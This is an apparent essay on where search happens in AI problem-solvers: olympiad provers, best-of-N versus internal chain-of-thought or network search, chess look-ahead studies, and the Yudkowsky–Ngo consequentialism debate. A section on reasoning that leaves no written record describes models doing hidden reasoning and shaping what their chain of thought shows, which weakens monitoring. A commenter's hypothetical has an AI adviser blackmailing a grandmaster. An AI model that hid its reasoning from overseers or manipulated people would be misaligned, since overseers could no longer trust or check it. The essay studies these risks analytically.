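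Anthropic treated the attempts equally with one small exception, replacing a solution that reached the 256,000-token limit before it was finished with a new attempt at a lower effort setting. This removed a solution for being unfinished rather than wrong, though a stuck model may be more likely to reach the limit.

The 24 correct solutions suggest a very high success rate per attempt. If each attempt independently had a 90% chance of being right, all 24 would be right only about 8% of the time. Opus 5 had no selector, so choosing among samples contributed nothing to its score, and even a perfect selector could hardly have improved it. Opus 5 therefore meets neither the wide nor the narrow definition of search at the level of complete attempts.

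We can't tell from this result how Deep Think won its medal a year earlier. M3's scores on the 2025 problems show that selection and repair could raise a model to gold-medal level on that exam. But they are not necessary for a perfect olympiad score, since Opus 5 reached one without them. It did have up to 256,000 tokens per attempt, in which it could try an approach, find a flaw and start another.

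## Where a model's own deliberation ends and an outside procedure begins

Claude Opus 5 had no outside selector, but it could still have compared approaches within a single attempt. If a program that samples several solutions and keeps the best is searching, then a model that does much the same in its own text is arguably searching too.

External search is run by a human-written program that calls the model. Internal search is carried out by the model itself, either in its chain of thought or in the hidden computation behind each token. The distinction concerns where a search happens, so it can apply under both the wide and the narrow definition of search. The wide definition is more useful here because it covers most of the disputed cases, while the narrow one, tree search, excludes some of them.

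### Four ways to draw the line

Four questions could separate a model's own deliberation from an outside procedure: who wrote the loop that produces and compares candidates, where the candidates are, what scores them, and whether someone could change the scoring rule without retraining the model. The table applies these questions to four kinds of system. A model's context is the text it can read while it writes.

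| System | Who wrote the loop? | Where are the candidates? | What scores them? | Can someone swap the scoring rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with a separate scorer | Programmers | In separate texts | Another model | Yes, by plugging in another scorer |
| Self-selection | Programmers | In separate texts, then in the model's context | The same model | Partly, by changing the instructions for judging |
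| One long chain of thought that backtracks | Nobody directly; the habit comes from training | In the model's context | The same model | Only by changing the request |
| A model trained to open its own branches | Training, plus a program that runs the branches | In separate branches, then in the model's context | The same model | Only by changing the request |

Best-of-N with a separate scorer counts as external on every question, and the long chain counts as internal. Whether the other two systems count as external or internal depends on which question matters most.

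It is a poor test, by itself, to call a search internal whenever one network both proposes and scores the steps. AlphaProof's tree search would count as internal under that test, although it is a standard example of a search program built around a network.

The location of the candidates can also be misleading, because a programmer can move them into the model's context by pasting them into a prompt. In Zhao and colleagues' self-selection system, the responses were never all in Gemini's context at once. Putting them all there would not have given the model any more control over the procedure.

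Whether someone can replace the scoring rule has the clearest practical consequences. If a programmer replaces a best-of-N system's scorer that rewards rigorous proofs with one that rewards short proofs, the same program will start to return short proofs. A model that works in one long chain has no separate scorer to replace. A user can ask it for a short proof, but the result depends on how well training prepared it to judge length and validity together. Self-selection is in between, because the program sends a separate judging request whose wording anyone can change.

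The test closest to what people usually mean by an outside procedure is whether people wrote it. By that test, self-selection would be external, since a human-written program sets how many samples to draw and when the model judges them. But people can also write a search procedure and then train a model to carry it out in its own deliberation.

### Chess with the search outside and inside

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, built both external and internal search around the same model. It has 2.7 billion parameters and learned only from written records of board games. Given a chess position as text, it lists legal moves, estimates the chance of winning after each, and writes out the position a move leads to.

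In the external version, a program runs an AlphaZero-style tree search. It stores the tree, selects which line to explore next and passes the results back to the root. The model supplies everything else, including the rules of chess, so the program doesn't need a chess engine to determine which moves are legal.

Playing strength rose steadily with the number of simulations, each of which follows one line down the tree and evaluates the position at its end. The ratings below are in Elo, the scale used to rank chess players.

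| Version | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 2923 |
| With 100 simulations per move | 2988 |
| With 500 simulations | 3131 |
| With 2,000 simulations | 3209 |
| Stockfish, a leading chess engine, at level 20 | 3474 |

The 286-point rating gap between the model alone and the version with 2,000 simulations corresponds to an expected score of about 84% for the higher-rated one in games between them. The ratings are rough because the scale comes from fast games, and the versions with tree search are too slow to play at that speed.

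In the internal version, the model itself writes the tree in a single stretch of text. The prompt sets how many moves to consider at each position and how many levels to go down. The model then lists the best moves, writes out the resulting positions, rates the replies and carries the values back up the tree.

Suppose the model considers moves A and B. After A, the opponent's replies leave the model with winning chances of 70%, 65% and 20%. After B, they leave 55%, 52% and 50%. The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the model, so A is worth 20% and B is worth 50%, and the model should play B. In one printed example, the model's first estimate favoured a move to d6. After writing out the three best lines one step further, the model switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

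Schultz and colleagues taught the model this procedure by training it on trees written as text, which they built from Stockfish's evaluations of positions. In a test on 5,980 positions, the model wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time. It also played better when it wrote larger trees, up to four moves wide and two levels deep. These results aren't directly comparable with those for external search, because the researchers stopped the internal-search games as soon as one side had a decisive advantage.

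The internal version meets even the narrow definition, since the model rates unfinished lines of play and extends the best ones. A system can therefore do tree search without an outside search program. Even if Deep Think turned out to be one model writing one text, it could still be doing tree search within that text.

The experiment also shows that authorship involves both who designed a search and what executes it. People designed both searches, but a program executes one and the model's weights execute the other. Both are external if the line depends on who designed them. The researchers' own terms fit better with a line based on what executes the search when the question arrives, which makes only the program's search external.

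The two versions also differ in how easily their scoring rule can be changed. A programmer could make the external version play to lose by reversing how the program uses the model's estimates. In the internal version, the model has learned to carry the values up the tree and name the best move, so the same change would probably require new training.

### One long chain or many separate samples

A model that searches within a single chain of thought can learn from its failures as it goes. Experiments show that whether this works better than drawing separate samples depends on the task and on how the model learned to backtrack.

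In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on two puzzles, CountDown and Sudoku. In CountDown, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. At each step, the player picks a pair of numbers and one of 4 operations. There are 6 possible pairs at the first step, 3 at the second and 1 at the third, which makes 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 possible paths. The Sudoku boards were hard, with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

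One model learned to solve puzzles from records of depth-first search, which follows one path until it fails and then returns to the last choice. This model backtracked within a single chain. Another model learned only from correct solutions and drew many separate samples for each puzzle, and the researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any sample was right.

With equal computation, separate samples did better on CountDown and the backtracking chain did better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference largely to search depth. A CountDown solution takes three operations, while a Sudoku solution takes about 60 entries. As in the ten-step proof, keeping the correct part of an attempt matters more when solutions are long.

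Qin and colleagues also found two problems with the training on CountDown:

- The model copied a poor method. The depth-first search that produced its training records solved only 57% of the puzzles. Larger models did no better, because they were already close to the limit of what they were copying. The model that saw only solutions found more efficient methods and solved most puzzles within ten attempts.
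- It wrote too much. When the researchers removed one intermediate step from the training records, the model learned to do that step without writing it down, and it performed about as well as separate sampling.

A long chain also takes more computation than several short ones with the same total length. The model compares each new token with every earlier one in its chain, so one chain of 8,000 tokens needs about 32 million comparisons, while eight chains of 1,000 tokens need about 4 million in total. These comparisons are only part of the computation, but their number grows with the square of the chain's length.

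After reinforcement learning, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the CountDown puzzles, more than the search it had originally copied. The other model's first attempts improved, solving just over 40% of the puzzles, so much of the selection became unnecessary. Much of the remaining selection became ineffective because the model's samples were now so similar that drawing more of them helped little.

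The CountDown result is compatible with the Game24 experiment by Ugadiarov and colleagues, in which tree search easily beat best-of-N on almost the same puzzle. Their tree search was a program guided by learned scores, whereas Qin and colleagues' model imitated a weak search from memory. The CountDown comparison also favours sampling because the answers are easy to check, so the selector made no mistakes, unlike selectors for proofs in ordinary prose.

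In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) studied another kind of sequence, in which a program prompts a model for a complete answer, shows it that answer and prompts it to try again. The loop runs outside the model, but the earlier answers are in the model's context. Because each step produces a whole answer, the results don't directly measure backtracking within one chain of thought.

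The researchers tested Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, on competition mathematics and programming. For the same number of answers, independent samples gave better results than successive ones. They examined three explanations:

- Selection. Parallel sampling ends with a vote or a choice, while the sequence simply returns its last answer. Applying the same selection to the sequence narrowed the gap in programming but didn't close it.
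- Length. The sequence gives the model more text to read. But when the researchers put 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before each programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.2% with a single sample, compared with 62.2% without the extra text. The best of eight samples solved 77.8% in both cases.
- Lack of exploration. With earlier answers in view, the models thought for less time and often repeated themselves. In one example, two consecutive solutions used the same mistaken argument and reached 147, although the correct answer was 735.

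Similarity measurements supported the last explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs had an average similarity of 0.88 (1 means identical) when it wrote them independently and 0.97 when it had seen all its earlier ones. Gu and colleagues also found attention patterns in Qwen3 that are associated with copying earlier text.

When the researchers showed each model the errors its program made on the hidden tests used for grading, the sequence caught up with parallel sampling for two of the three models. Real users rarely have this information.

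Where the candidates are kept therefore affects how well a search works, even if it is a weak basis for classifying one. A system could preserve variety by writing the attempts separately, then combine them so that the model can reuse what it has found.

### Models that open their own branches

Some models learn to run parallel lines of reasoning themselves. In *Parallel-R1*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write normally until it produces a special marker. Several lines of reasoning start from that point. When they finish, the model writes a summary that draws on all of them and continues from there. It can do this each time it produces the marker.

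Models had rarely seen text written in parallel branches, so Zheng and colleagues first needed examples. Given simple instructions, an existing model produced correctly formatted branches for 83.7% of easy school problems but for none of the harder competition problems. The researchers therefore taught the format on easy problems and used reinforcement learning to extend it to hard ones.

A model rewarded only for correct answers may stop branching, while one rewarded for every branch may branch unnecessarily. The best method tested alternated between rewarding accuracy alone and rewarding both accuracy and branching.

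Early in training, the model used the branches to try different solutions. Later, it mostly used them to check an answer in several ways. The early behaviour fits the wide definition if the summary keeps the best solution. The later behaviour fits it less well, because the branches check one answer instead of producing several candidates. Inspecting the program that runs the branches wouldn't reveal this difference.

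Zheng and colleagues also found that a temporary phase of parallel branching during training could improve the final model, so the benefit of exploring in parallel can persist in the weights. The model reached 25.6% on the 2025 AIME, a relative gain of 42.9% over their baseline.

*ParaThinker* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses a more rigid design. The model always writes several independent paths and then a summary, so it doesn't decide when to branch. Each path begins with its own trained marker, which encourages a different line of thought. The model writes each path without access to the others, then writes the summary with access to all of them.

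The researchers wanted to avoid "Tunnel Vision", their term for early mistakes committing a model to a bad approach. To test for it, they took the first 100 to 1,600 tokens of failed solutions and had a small model continue from them. The longer the flawed opening, the less often the model recovered. A model can backtrack within a chain of thought, but it may not go back far enough.

With eight paths, ParaThinker improved average accuracy over ordinary sequential reasoning by 12.3% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 7.5% for one with 7 billion. It took only 7.1% longer, because the hardware can generate the paths in parallel. Its advantage over voting was smaller, at 4.3% and 2.0%, but a summary can also combine proofs, which a vote can't.

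These systems move part of the loop from the program into the weights. In Parallel-R1, the model decides when to branch and how to use the results, but an ordinary program starts the branches and returns their text. In ParaThinker, people fixed the order of the stages, and the model learned in training what to do in each. Both systems are partly internal and partly external, so saying which decisions the model makes is more informative than calling either system one or the other.

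Gu and colleagues say this line of research began with Deep Think, and describe it as bringing parallel sampling inside the writing of a single solution. Google has said that reinforcement learning encourages Deep Think to use its extended reasoning paths. That would fit such a design, but it would also fit a fixed program that calls a model trained to make good use of several drafts.

### Search inside the network

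A network can also compare options before it writes anything. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that is "internally searching" a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective explicitly represented within the system. This definition is narrower than Yudkowsky's, which requires only that a system reliably hit a small target.

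Whether best-of-N counts as an optimiser depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The whole procedure qualifies because it contains both a search and an explicit score, but the language model inside it doesn't qualify merely because a program chooses among its outputs. To decide whether the model itself is an optimiser, researchers have to look at its internal computation.

Chess is a useful example because strong networks can play it without a search program. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 10 million games in which Stockfish had evaluated the legal moves. The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans and a rating of 2299 against other programs.

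Ruoss and colleagues say that their chess network uses no explicit search, which is true on the narrow definition. But the network only predicts the chance of winning for a given position and one possible move. A separate program runs it on every legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest prediction. This counts as search on the wide definition, and it happens outside the network. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to name a move directly, which removes this outside comparison.

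Tree search still made other networks much stronger. In the same study's tournament, the part of the chess program Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves scored 2292 on its own, while the full program scored 2858 with 400 simulations per move.

Leela's move-proposing network has been the main subject of attempts to find search inside a network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether it uses information about future moves or only recognises patterns on the current board. They studied puzzles in which the player makes a move, the opponent replies and the player moves again, and they found three kinds of evidence:

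- They ran the network on a position and on a slightly altered version, then copied the internal activity for one square from the altered run into the original. The squares where later moves would land had unusually large effects on the network's choice of first move.
- They blocked a single connection that carried information from the square of the player's second move to that of the first. This also made the correct first move much less likely.
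- They trained a simple readout to predict the player's second move from the network's activity before the first.

The network therefore represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one, at least in some positions. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the work and found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that it considers several lines of play, which is closer to search than following one line. Its look-ahead varied greatly between positions.

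But even when the network finds a move by looking ahead, it may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's final move-choosing stage to the activity at each of its 15 layers to see which move the network would have played if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Using criteria similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

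The look-ahead was still working in the forgotten puzzles. The same three tests gave similar results, though some effects were smaller. However, the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. Most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal activity to counteract this tendency, it recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

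Leela also has a part that predicts who will win, but its move-proposing network didn't consistently choose moves by that prediction. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the predictor gave the player a better chance after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A simple outside program that compared those two positions would usually have corrected the mistake.

This evidence supports internal look-ahead, and perhaps a limited internal search. It doesn't show that Leela's network is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which would require evidence that the network compares alternatives using an explicit internal objective and that this comparison determines its output. The forgotten puzzles are evidence against a simple version of that claim, but the network might still search this way in other positions.

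The findings also don't carry over directly to proofs, because Leela learned from the results of millions of tree searches in a game with fixed rules, while a language model learns from text and from rewards on many kinds of task. But the findings do show that a network answering without an outside program doesn't rule out internal search.

### Reasoning that leaves no written record

The chain of thought is the easiest place to look for search in a language model, because a reader can count the approaches the model tries and see where it abandons one. This evidence is reliable only if the text reflects the computation that produced the answer.

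*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined grade-school mathematics in a setting where the models had no reason to hide anything. Correct answers often came with invalid written reasoning, especially on harder problems. In such cases, the written steps can't fully explain how the model reached the answer. A chain of thought that describes several options and rejects all but one is therefore weak evidence that comparing those options decided the outcome.

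Search can also happen without appearing in the text. Qin and colleagues' CountDown model learned to do one step of its search silently, and larger models can do more. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reported that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity to build better models, so ordinary progress also increases how much reasoning a model can do unseen.

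draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of the same relationship and called on all the leading companies to publish their figures. OpenAI also found that some changes to a model's architecture improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought shows. The researchers describe these abilities as imperfect indicators of how well people can monitor a model, but expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

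A model can do only a limited amount of computation silently. Each token passes through a fixed number of processing steps, which researchers call the model's depth. A calculation that needs more steps in a row has to continue through later tokens, usually by writing down intermediate results. A model might compare a few next steps in a proof before writing one, but a long search with many dependent stages would normally leave some trace in the text.

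Changes to a model's architecture can relax this limit. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report in The Information, based on an anonymous source, that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", running the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report, but said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that the model still has to write down much of its reasoning.

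A complete transcript of Deep Think's olympiad work would show how many drafts the system wrote, whether it revised them and whether it returned to earlier ones. A transcript with only a single confident proof would rule out choosing among complete drafts, but the model could still have compared possible steps before writing each one.

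## What the answer means for the claim that capable AI must plan over outcomes

Yudkowsky and Ngo used mathematics as a test case for the consequentialism claim in September 2021, almost four years before Deep Think's gold medal. Their remarks show what kind of theorem prover each had in mind, so we can compare Deep Think with what they imagined.

### What Yudkowsky and Ngo expected of mathematics

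Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view of intelligence ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. He imagined a training process in which one side sets theorems and the other proves them, and thought the prover could become far better than any human without acquiring goals about the world. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, seemed to him to support this because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being much of an agent. He added that training on mathematics does not reward surviving or seeking power, which evolution shaped humans to do.

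Yudkowsky replied that his view ruled out very little. But he thought Ngo underestimated how much theorem proving has in common with other skills, because Ngo didn't know what proving theorems requires. Humans do mathematics with brains that evolved for making handaxes and dealing with other humans. Yudkowsky thought anyone who understood how they do this would find it more plausible that skill at proofs could carry over to manipulating people.

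He did describe one kind of prover that he considered less dangerous. He imagined that a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of two whole numbers and their sum, would somehow save the world. In that case, he said, a plausible plan would be to build a shallow mind that memorised a huge number of simple proof patterns through self-play. Wide memory and deep search would make up for its lack of understanding. He wasn't sure this would work.

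A little later, he said that human mathematicians pursue goals, since they prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. Someone might build a mathematician that worked more like GPT-3, but it would still need "some Alpha-Zero-like outer framework to supply the direction of search". He thought the framework might be powerful enough without reasoning about itself, so a superhuman prover of formal theorems that wasn't an agent might be much easier to build.

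Yudkowsky also compared GPT-3 with MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays games by tree search. With more computing time, MuZero can search more deeply before each move, but nobody could run GPT-3 at greater search depth. This was partly why he doubted that dangerous AI would look exactly like GPT-3. He expected dangerous AI to have some setting that people could increase to make it more powerful.

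His colleague Nate Soares thought mathematics was closer to other fields. In a passage introducing *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a transcript from the same month, Soares wrote that good theorem proving would be "a hair's breadth away" from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. He excluded bad theorem proving but did not define the difference between good and bad.

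AlphaProof, with its trained network, tree search and machine-checkable proofs, resembles the prover that Yudkowsky considered less dangerous. A commenter on *AI achieves silver medal standard* called it a rather narrow system, somewhat like the original AlphaGo. Deep Think resembles that prover less, since it is a mode of a general-purpose language model and writes ordinary prose, and Google hasn't said whether anything like AlphaZero's search directs it.

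### Three readings of the claim

People who use the olympiad result as evidence can have quite different claims in mind:

- **Outside search.** Hard problems need a search program around the model. This is closest to Yudkowsky's remark about an outer framework. AlphaZero performs tree search, so the narrow definition of search is the natural one here.
- **Search anywhere.** Hard problems need search somewhere, but it could take place in a program, in the chain of thought or in the network's hidden computation.
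- **Consequentialist work.** Solving hard problems reliably is consequentialist work, whatever mechanism does it. This was Yudkowsky's position when he compared an AI to a malfunctioning time machine.

| Reading | If Deep Think's method is search | If it isn't | What would test the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside search | One more case that fits | A counterexample at olympiad level | Removing the program |
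| Search anywhere | Fits, but doesn't show that search was needed | Undecided, since the model may search internally | Examining the network and its reasoning |
| Consequentialist work | No change | No change | Seeing whether the skill carries over to plans about the world |

Only the claim about outside search depends on how we label Deep Think. If Google disclosed that a program scores Deep Think's unfinished proofs and extends the best ones, Deep Think would fit the claim. That wouldn't show that the program was necessary, because the model might have won the medal without it. If the system only writes several proofs and merges them, it is a counterexample, at least for olympiad problems. Under the wide definition, Deep Think would fit the claim even if a program only picked the best finished proof. But the claim would then be only that hard problems require comparing at least two answers,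 which is far weaker than what Yudkowsky said about AlphaZero.

Other systems test the claim better, because their developers have said more about how the systems ran. OpenAI's 2025 system worked through two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet access, according to Scientific American. Willison quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who called it "a next-word prediction machine". A system without tools can still draw many samples and choose among them, so these accounts don't rule out an outside search, though Bubeck's description suggests there was none. Claude Opus 5 is a clearer case, because its perfect score in 2026 involved no surrounding program and no selector. Olympiad problems therefore don't require an outside search program, whatever Google used in 2025.

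A defender of the claim could reply that the olympiad is a contest for school students, while Yudkowsky was talking about superhuman provers. Longer proofs give a single attempt more chances to go wrong, so an outside program could still become necessary at some length. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim to one about how long a proof must be before an outside program is necessary.

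The other reply is that the outer framework may operate during training. AlphaZero uses its tree search in training as well as in play, and its network learns to imitate the moves the search selects. Developers who train a language model with rewards also have it make many attempts and reinforce the successful ones. The direction would then come from a process that ended before anyone posed the olympiad problem. This may well be true of Opus 5, but anyone who makes this reply can no longer claim that the finished system needs a search program around it.

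### Search inside the model

The claim that hard problems need search somewhere, whether outside the model or in its own reasoning, is harder to refute. If Deep Think uses an outside tree search, it fits the claim. If it doesn't, we would next have to look for search in the model's own reasoning, as we already do for Opus 5. Deciding whether parallel sampling counts as explicit search would not settle whether the model searches there.

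A commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* suggested that training may have put a theorem verifier inside the language model. If developers reward a model for valid proofs, learning to recognise them is one good way to get the reward. A model with such a verifier could write a step, notice a flaw and try another, which is search on the wide definition. But the same commenter noted that gradient descent, the training procedure, tends to find shortcuts and shallow solutions. A gold medal alone doesn't show whether training produced a verifier or something shallower.

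Unfamiliar problems could help distinguish planning from learned rules of thumb. One contributor to a forum discussion argued that rules of thumb learned in training become less reliable the further a problem is from the training data. A system that plans can revise or replace its rules when they stop working. On this argument, a model that kept succeeding on problems very unlike its training data would probably be doing some kind of search. Olympiad problems are only a moderate test because, although each is new, most draw on familiar topics and techniques.

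Researchers can also look inside the network, as they have done with chess programs that use information about future moves. Nobody has published a comparable study of Deep Think working on a proof. If such a study found that a model went straight from problem to proof without comparing options in its text or its hidden computation, that model would be a counterexample to the claim.

### Work that needs no search program

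The claim about consequentialist work doesn't depend on Deep Think's method, and the olympiad doesn't otherwise test it. Yudkowsky had already granted that a superhuman prover might not be an agent, so a prover without goals about the world wouldn't contradict him. A prover with such goals would interest him a great deal, but an exam of six proofs isn't designed to reveal them.

He was worried about a different kind of work. In a later conversation with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in November 2021, he said that AI able to do better alignment research would be dangerous because of the power of the work, not because of how the AI did it. If ordinary training produced that ability without any search program, he would conclude only that ordinary training had become able to produce something dangerous.

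The olympiad results are weak evidence about whether AI abilities develop together. Yudkowsky had said that a system trained on theorem proving would probably be slower than others to generalise to dangerous abilities, particularly if developers confined the network to pattern recognition and kept the search separate. AlphaProof fits that description, but the systems that won gold a year later were general language models. According to Willison, Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company hadn't trained its model specifically for olympiad problems. The commenter who proposed an internal verifier doubted that this meant much, since the model could still have trained on other kinds of proofs.

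Someone who shares Yudkowsky's worries could therefore find the 2025 result more troubling than the 2024 one. The 2025 system may no longer use a separate search, but it also lacks the narrowness that made a theorem prover seem relatively safe to Yudkowsky. But a model's ability to write both essays and proofs doesn't show that it pursues goals of its own.

### Whether an outside loop is good news

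The two sides also disagree about which answer should worry people. There are arguments that finding a search program inside Deep Think would be good news and finding none would be bad news, though the opposite seems true at first.

If the loop that compares candidates runs outside the network, programmers can read it, replace its scoring rule, record every candidate and its score, and limit the number of candidates. They can do none of this directly if the same comparison happens inside the network. Yudkowsky's own remark about keeping the search separate is consistent with this, though he added that it wasn't a general formula for safety.

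But an outside loop also adds the kind of setting Yudkowsky worried about. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he imagined a system that its owners could make more powerful by adding computing resources, long before anyone had made it safe to run at full strength. A cautious developer might keep the setting low, but Yudkowsky feared that others would obtain the code and run it with "higher bounds on the for loops", meaning more repetitions of the search. In a best-of-N program, N is such a bound, and anyone with a copy of the program can change it.

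Recent work on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) shows that this dial can have a large effect. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that compares several complete plans before carrying one out. The table gives the share of tasks the system completed when DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulated the effects of each plan.

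| Tasks | 1 plan | 4 plans | 16 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 62% | 78% | 86% |
| AppWorld, hardest level | 33% | 45% | 64% |
| Office tasks across three applications | 13% | 18% | 23% |

Sampling more candidates doesn't always improve results much. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model propose several actions at every turn of command-line tasks while a stronger model chose among them. With K2-Horizon, the larger of two proposing models, the success rate was 73.3% without selection, 77.9% with four candidates per turn and 76.7% with eight. With the smaller Qwen3.6, the rates were 47.5%, 52.8% and 55.2%. The models generated 3.6 to 8.7 times as much text with selection as without it, and a selector's mistakes can limit how much sampling helps, however many samples are drawn.

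Developers can now also adjust how much computation a language model uses on a problem. GPT-3 answered without a long chain of thought, but current models can reason for longer when their developers allow it. Deep Think's score rose as it used more computation per problem, and Opus 5 had different effort settings. Yudkowsky's contrast with MuZero therefore no longer separates language models from search programs. Developers can still cap the length of a chain of thought, but they can't tell from the cap which options the model compared within it.

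### Choosing a proof and choosing a plan

The same loop can select for very different properties. When Lean checks a proof, the result depends only on the text and the rules of logic. If two proofs of a theorem are valid and one contains an idea that would transform an industry, Lean accepts both. Selecting for validity doesn't favour the proof with the larger effect on the world, however many candidates a program draws.

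Unlike a proof, a plan is good or bad depending on what happens when someone carries it out. To rank plans by outcome, a system needs a way to predict their effects and a way to determine which effects are better, neither of which a theorem prover needs.

A reader of the 2021 conversations used this difference to argue that searching for proofs isn't the dangerous kind of search, because solving a mathematical problem "doesn't steer the universe into any particular place at all". Perhaps, then, a powerful theorem prover could safely solve part of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI do what people intend.

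Respondents objected mainly that nobody could state the theorem, and they put little weight on any danger from the proof search. One asked how the reader would state that an AI will put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate without destroying the world. Another explained that a function that takes an accurate description of the world and picks the best action certainly exists (mathematicians call it argmax), but it is useful only to someone who can supply that description. That person needs a good simplified model of the world, a way to calculate what follows from each action, and a way to judge how good the result is. Anyone who had all three would already have solved most of the problem.

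This exchange explains why proof search seems comparatively safe and why it might not achieve what the reader hoped. Proof search needs no description of the world, so by itself it doesn't select actions that change the world in a particular way. The people who use the proof have to supply everything that connects it to reality.

The argument is strongest when a formal checker does the scoring. When a person or a model judges a proof, the score depends on whether the judge accepts it, and a judge may accept a persuasive mistake. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky would see science as harder to make safe than theorem proving partly because humans have to understand and assess the results, and Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor. Google's move from Lean in 2024 to ordinary prose in 2025 therefore shifted selection slightly from valid proofs towards proofs that a judge approves. How much this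 matters depends on how good the judge is, and Google hasn't disclosed what judged Deep Think's proofs before it submitted them.

Yudkowsky named two other differences between mathematics and science. Scientists form hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist has to model that world. They also design experiments, which means looking for a setup whose consequences will show which hypothesis is right. He considered an AI that only analysed data it did not help produce, such as particle collider records, to be more dangerous than a theorem prover but perhaps less dangerous than an AI that ran its own experiments. A system has to select more by effects in the world as its task moves from proving theorems to analysing data to running experiments.

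A commenter used Ngo's example of beating a chess grandmaster to show that an AI adviser's recommendations can depend heavily on what it scores. If it scores positions on the board, it recommends chess moves. If it scores the chance of winning in real life, it has to consider everything else that might affect the result. The commenter imagined it telling its user to ask the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid, hinting that the user knew about an affair, so that the grandmaster would try to lose gracefully. The response was that a more agentic adviser might win more often, but a system can play extremely well without being that agentic. Training for excellent chess therefore doesn't have to produce a more agentic adviser.

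### Plans chosen for something other than their outcomes

Ngo thought a system might choose plans based on properties that aren't just about outcomes. Shah, summarizing the debate, gave deference to a human user as an example. More concretely, a system might accept only plans in which a person can reverse every step, or plans that spend no more than a fixed sum.

Yudkowsky replied by asking what criterion selects the plan. If the system chooses plans that humans will approve, it still selects for an outcome, which is human approval. And if the plan has to work in a complicated world, something must have matched it to that world. He compared giving a bureaucrat a goal with giving them a book of rules. The goal can be short because the bureaucrat works out what it requires in each situation, whereas rules that achieved the same result would have to cover every situation in advance and would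 be unmanageably long.

This is a good argument against choosing plans by their properties alone. It is weaker against a mixed method that uses properties to rule out some plans and expected outcomes to rank the rest, because that method still selects on outcomes.

The protection then depends on how the system checks whether a plan has the property. A program can check a spending limit by adding up the payments in the plan, but checking that nobody will get hurt requires predicting what happens later, and those predictions can be wrong.

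### The same loop with actions

Li and colleagues' method selects among action plans the way best-of-N selects among proofs. An agent can't safely try 16 plans in a company's live computer system, since one plan might delete a file that another needs, so they use a simulator to predict the result of each action. The simulator looks up facts in the live system without changing anything, and runs small programs when a prediction needs exact calculation. The method then scores the simulated outcomes, and the agent carries out only the selected plan.

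*How To Train Your World Model* (2026) describes a version that chooses one action at a time. A language model lists candidate actions, a simulator predicts what the agent would observe after each, and the agent takes the action whose predicted result scores highest. In both systems, the simulator is what Yudkowsky called the result function, and another function scores the result. Both select by expected outcome because their designers built them to do so.

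The loop therefore changes little between proofs and plans. The candidates become actions, and the scorer evaluates their predicted results. Yudkowsky thought one line of code separated a planner from a system that acts, and that line might well be the command that executes the selected plan.

But the predictor is much harder to supply. On retail customer-service tasks, an earlier method that predicts results from a fixed summary of the computer system completed only 19% of tasks with 16 plans to choose from. Li and colleagues' simulator, which looks up what it needs, completed 89%. A similar difficulty arises in robotics. In *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), a robot generated several actions and images of their expected results. Choosing at random succeeded 68.9% of the time, and always choosing the best of those actions would have succeeded 79.2% of the time. Choosing by the scores that the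 researchers tested recovered little of this gain.

### What agents show about stronger selection

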